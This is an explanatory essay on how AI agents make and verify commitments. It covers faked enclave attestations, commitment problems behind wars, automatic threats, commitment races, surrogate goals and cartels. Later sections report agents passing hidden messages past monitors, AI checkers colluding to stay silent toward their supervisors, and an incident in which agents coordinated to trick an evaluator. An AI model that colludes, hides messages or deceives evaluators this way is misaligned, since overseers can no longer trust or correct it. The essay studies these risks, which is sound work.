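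Some caution about a valid result may even be justified. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that it is in a real enclave. A real enclave passes the check 99% of the time, and a dishonest host can fake a pass 80% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the enclave is real is

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.55,

and after a failure it is about 0.05. A dishonest host has reason to fake a pass but not a failure, so a failure should affect the agent more. This can't explain why a valid attestation reduced disclosure in some models, since a pass should never make an enclave seem less likely.

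### What the disclosure scores measure

The tool in the experiment returned text stating that an Intel enclave had passed its checks, but there was no enclave and no real attestation. The researchers reason that a real attestation would look much the same to an LLM, which learns about its surroundings only through text. That makes the experiment a reasonable test of how models read such evidence. It also shows how easily someone could fool them, because every agent that opened up after the "valid" attestation was relying on a false one.

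Bottazzi and Park measured how much the models revealed and used this to infer how secure the models believed they were. They assume that a model reveals more when it feels safer, but acknowledge that the relationship may be more complicated for some models. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 revealed around 60% of the secret even after the prompt told them that messages could leak, so they may have just been willing to share. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed only 25% after a valid attestation, but it might have believed the attestation and still bargained cautiously. The prompt told all the agents to balance progress on the deal against the risk of leaks, and warned them that real enclaves are not perfectly secure. The score also covers only the agent's first reply, when a sensible negotiator might hold something back.

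In the inspection deal, firm B can use an ordinary program instead of an LLM to check the attestation and block the payment if the check fails, much as AP2 requires for mandates. But an LLM still has to decide how much to reveal in a negotiation, or whether an unfamiliar program offers enough protection for a particular deal.

A better experiment would have agents play the inspection deal inside real enclaves. Some would receive genuine attestations, some forged ones and some none, and the researchers would tell them how common forgeries were so that each case had a correct choice. Before choosing, the agents should also estimate how likely the other side is to pay, which would separate what they believe from what they do. Bottazzi and Park leave open the problem that outsiders could not read and score an agent's replies in a real enclave. This design avoids that problem because the enclave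 could release only the agent's estimate and choice, and keep the rest of the conversation secret.

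## Does a greater ability to make commitments lead to better outcomes?

If researchers solved these problems, agents could bind themselves to almost anything and check one another's commitments. The two firms would get their inspections, and many other deals would become possible. But firm A could also use the same tools to back a threat against firm B, or to commit to demanding most of the gains from a deal.

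### Conflicts that a commitment could prevent

Much of the case for stronger commitments comes from research on war. War destroys lives and resources, so two rational states should both prefer some settlement to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what prevents them from reaching one.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both would do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70.

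Fearon finds two main reasons why states might fight even when both would gain from a settlement. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to bluff about it, or they may be unable to commit themselves to keeping the settlement. He illustrates the second problem with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim can't retaliate.

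States are in the same position if attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if B does. A then needs at least 65 to prefer peace and B needs at least 45, which together exceed the territory's value. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large. Europe's leaders, for example, had the same weapons before July 1914 and remained at peace.

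He considers shifts in power more important. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year, and each state values every year's income 10% less than the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 1,000. State B has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from next year on, and a war costs each side 100. Fighting now is worth 600 − 100 = 500 to B. Next year it will be worth only 300 − 100 = 200, so A will then offer B no more than that. Even if A gives B all of this year's income, peace is worth only 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 to B, so B attacks.

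If A could commit to permanently leaving B 55% of the income, B would get 550 from peace instead of 500 from war, and A would get 450 instead of 300. Both states agree about who is stronger, so better information would not prevent this war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) adds that explanations based on information often account poorly for prolonged conflicts.

Firms A and B could have a similar problem if A expected to have a much better negotiating agent next year. Leskelä suggests that AI systems with a much greater ability to commit than humans could avoid such conflicts, along with the cost of preparing for them. Fearon's models show how a failure to commit can cause a war, but they don't estimate how many wars it has caused. They also assume that no authority can enforce agreements, whereas two firms can usually go to court.

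### How an automatic threat becomes profitable

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it also makes threats credible. Suppose firm B has an early delivery slot at the factory, and the slot is worth 2 to either firm. Firm A demands the slot and threatens to run an advertising campaign against B if B refuses. The campaign would cost A 1 and B 4. The table shows how much each firm gains or loses, with A's result first.

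| | B gives up the slot | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A decides about the campaign after B answers | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| The campaign starts automatically if B refuses | 2, −2 | −1, −4 |

If A still has to decide on the campaign after B refuses to give up the slot, A will drop it to save 1. B can predict this and keep the slot. Suppose instead that A puts the money into a program that pays for the campaign unless B gives up the slot, and A cannot stop the program. B would lose 4 by refusing and only 2 by giving in, so it gives up the slot, A gains 2, and the campaign never runs.

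If B has also bound itself never to give in, the campaign runs and the firms lose a total of 5. B's commitment would have protected B if A had seen it in time, because A would then have had nothing to gain from the threat.

A may threaten even if it knows that many firms never give in. If a share r of firms have made such a commitment and A can't tell which, it expects

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r.

This is positive as long as r is below two thirds. If half of all firms never give in, threatening them brings A an average of 0.5, although half of the threats end in a campaign.

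A can reduce its own risk by making the campaign possible rather than certain. This is brinkmanship, the deliberate creation of a risk of an outcome neither side wants. If the program starts the campaign with a probability of 60%, B loses an average of 2.4 by refusing, so it still gives up the slot. When B never gives in, A loses an average of only 0.6. A now gains on average from making the threat as long as fewer than about 77% of firms have committed to never giving in.

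Promises can support extortion too. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the data.

However, Leskelä thinks that agents may find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion. Firm B will help to verify a promise that benefits it, but it has no reason to spend time and money verifying a threat. Similarly, a kidnapper can hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which anyone can understand at a glance and which are better suited to destructive threats than to complex trade agreements. A's advertising program is one such device.

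### The race to commit first

Agents can also use commitments to claim a larger share of a deal that both sides want. Suppose firms A and B can save 10 by ordering together. If neither can commit, they split the savings equally. Each could instead bind its agent to accept no less than 6, which would leave 4 for the other. If both firms do this, they quarrel and end up with 2 each.

| | B commits to 6 | B waits |
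|---|---|---|
| A commits to 6 | 2, 2 | 6, 4 |
| A waits | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

If B sees A's commitment before making its own, B does best to accept 4. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that having a self-executing contract is equivalent to committing first while the other player responds. Commitments that depend on other commitments can be even more powerful. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) describes a market in which the first vendor uses such a commitment to sell at full price, leaving the buyer with no gain from the purchase.

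Each firm therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo (2019) warns in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose only by expected consequences may commit too soon, sometimes with disastrous results. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may commit before either sees the other's commitment.

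In the example, suppose the firms decide without seeing each other's choice, and each commits with probability q. Committing is worth 2q + 6(1 − q) on average, and waiting is worth 4q + 5(1 − q). These are equal when q is one third, which gives an equilibrium in which each firm expects about 4.67 and one deal in nine ends in a quarrel. Both would be better off if neither could commit, since each would then get 5. (There are also two equilibria in which one firm commits and the other waits, but the firms would have to agree on who waits.)

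### Limits, conditions and second thoughts

The most direct remedy is to restrict what agents may commit to. Hammond and colleagues mention efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command, and suggest keeping humans involved in other high-stakes decisions. Leskelä suggests that agents that share a system for verifying commitments could ban its use for extortion.

Such a ban needs a definition of extortion. One test is whether A would still want to carry out the threat if the threat could not influence B. A would not pay for the campaign in that case, but it might well move its business to a cheaper supplier. However, an agent that punishes cheats even at a loss to itself also fails this test, and its threat may deter cheating. Firm A could also get around the ban by building its own device.

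Human involvement also has a drawback, because a threat or promise that a person can cancel is less credible. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues cite it as a deterrent that people could hardly have stopped once triggered. People who are able to intervene also may not do so. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

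Conditional commitments might prevent the quarrel over the savings. Firm A could commit to demanding 6 unless it finds that B has made the same demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough, because B could exploit A's commitment by making a high demand and refusing to revise it. A would then back down and get 4, so A may prefer an unconditional demand.

A could instead accept a demand for 6 only three quarters of the time. B gets 2 when A refuses, so B would expect 6 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25 = 5 from demanding 6. An equal split also gives B 5, so B gains nothing by demanding more. B has to know about this policy before it commits. If B sincerely believes that it deserves 6 and demands it anyway, a quarter of their negotiations will still end in a quarrel.

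Another possibility is a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. A and B would see that their demands were incompatible and could withdraw them. But each would rather the other withdrew, so the race could move to the end of the waiting period. The firms would also need some assurance that neither had made a binding commitment elsewhere.

### Making a carried-out threat less harmful

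Agents could also reduce the damage from failed bargaining without changing the bargaining itself. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every party better off, whatever their original strategies. One example is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal cares about.

Firm B could have its agent treat a threat by A to burn its own money exactly like a threat to run a campaign that costs A the same amount. A could then threaten to burn 1 instead, with the same chance of getting the slot. If B's agent refused and A carried out the threat, A would still lose 1, but B would lose nothing instead of 4.

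*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 invented scenarios. In each one, the researchers compared how often a model gave in to an ordinary threat with how often it gave in to an equally costly threat to burn money. They used GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and other models that are now old.

Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One trained the model on its own responses to the ordinary threats. The other used three separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation. The last prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't reason that burning money would do no harm.

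The researchers also checked whether the models responded differently to burning money when no threat was involved. In 1,216 such situations, the three-step method changed the models' tendency to prevent it by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, while training changed it by about 9 points.

Those results show that a developer can produce the right behaviour, at least in simple scenarios where the agent can only give in or refuse. But A also has to believe that B's agent will behave this way. Once A has switched to threatening to burn money, B would gain by secretly telling its agent to refuse, since refusing is now harmless. A would then have reason to go back to threatening the campaign. A surrogate goal therefore works only if B can credibly commit to keeping it.

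Other proposals make conflict milder for both sides. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) suggests settling a dispute through a "token game", with courts or reputation to enforce the result. In its example, an outcome worth v in the real dispute becomes worth 0.6v + 2, so outcomes worth 0 and 4 become worth 2 and 4.4. Everyone gains if the players make the same choices in the token game as they would in the real dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that bargain as before but switch to a better outcome if both programs propose the same one.

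Making conflict milder risks encouraging higher demands. Suppose such programs raise each firm's payoff from a quarrel over the savings from 2 to 3.5. If each firm still commits a third of the time, its average payoff rises from 4.67 to 4.83. But if the firms adjust to the lower risk, each commits two thirds of the time in the new equilibrium. 44% of deals then end in quarrels, up from 11%, and each firm's average payoff falls to 4.33.

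The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem and expects agents to take part only if doing so does not encourage others to demand more. How agents would check this is an open question. The Center also reports an informal impression, not a measured result, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about such arrangements.

### When cooperation harms other people

The example so far covers only the two firms. Suppose they also sell competing products, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, with the same payoffs as in the inspection deal. The firms together gain 2 by cooperating, but if high prices cost customers 3 in total, people are worse off overall.

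The tools that make the inspection deal work would also support this cartel. A court would refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract, but the firms could use a self-executing contract, which does not need one. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof that hides firm A's plans from B could also hide both firms' plans from a regulator.

Firms may not need any of these tools to collude. Hammond and colleagues describe the case of German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to avoid undercutting each other. Monitoring agents' messages to one another may not reveal collusion. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26% of the time.

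AI agents can also collude against the people who supervise them. Duclaux and colleagues see this danger in AI systems that check one another. If each system is tempted to report the other, the two face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means both staying silent, and transparency between them can sustain that silence. Developers may therefore want to limit what such systems can learn about one another.

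OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the incident suggests that agents can coordinate without formal commitments. According to Duclaux and colleagues, reports by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describe agents working together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. The agents all came from one developer, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents that work for competing firms.

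### Disagreements about facts and about interests

Some of the disagreement about stronger commitments is factual. Leskelä expects promises to be easier to verify than most threats, which would make better commitment tools mostly beneficial. This expectation may be wrong if simple devices are enough to make the most damaging threats believable. It is also unclear how often agents would commit before seeing what others had done, and whether they would raise their demands once conflict became milder.

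Researchers could test this by having LLM agents divide savings with and without the ability to make binding commitments. They could vary how long verification takes and how much the agents lose by quarrelling, then count both quarrels and successful deals. A test that offered only cooperative contracts would miss the main danger, so some agents should be able to make threats, and some deals should affect a third party whose losses count in the results.

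Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. When B gives up its delivery slot, A gains exactly what B loses, so the total does not show whether the threat did any harm. Anyone who objects to the threat must think that B had a right to the slot, or that A should not gain by threatening. Hammond and colleagues make a similar point about refusing to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives now to save more later. They regard such choices as a matter of principle as well as consequences.

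Whether the cartel is a good outcome depends on whose losses count. A developer that judges its agents only by what they earn for their principals would consider price-fixing a success. If the developer also counts the customers' losses, it has to build agents that refuse some commitments even when both firms want them.
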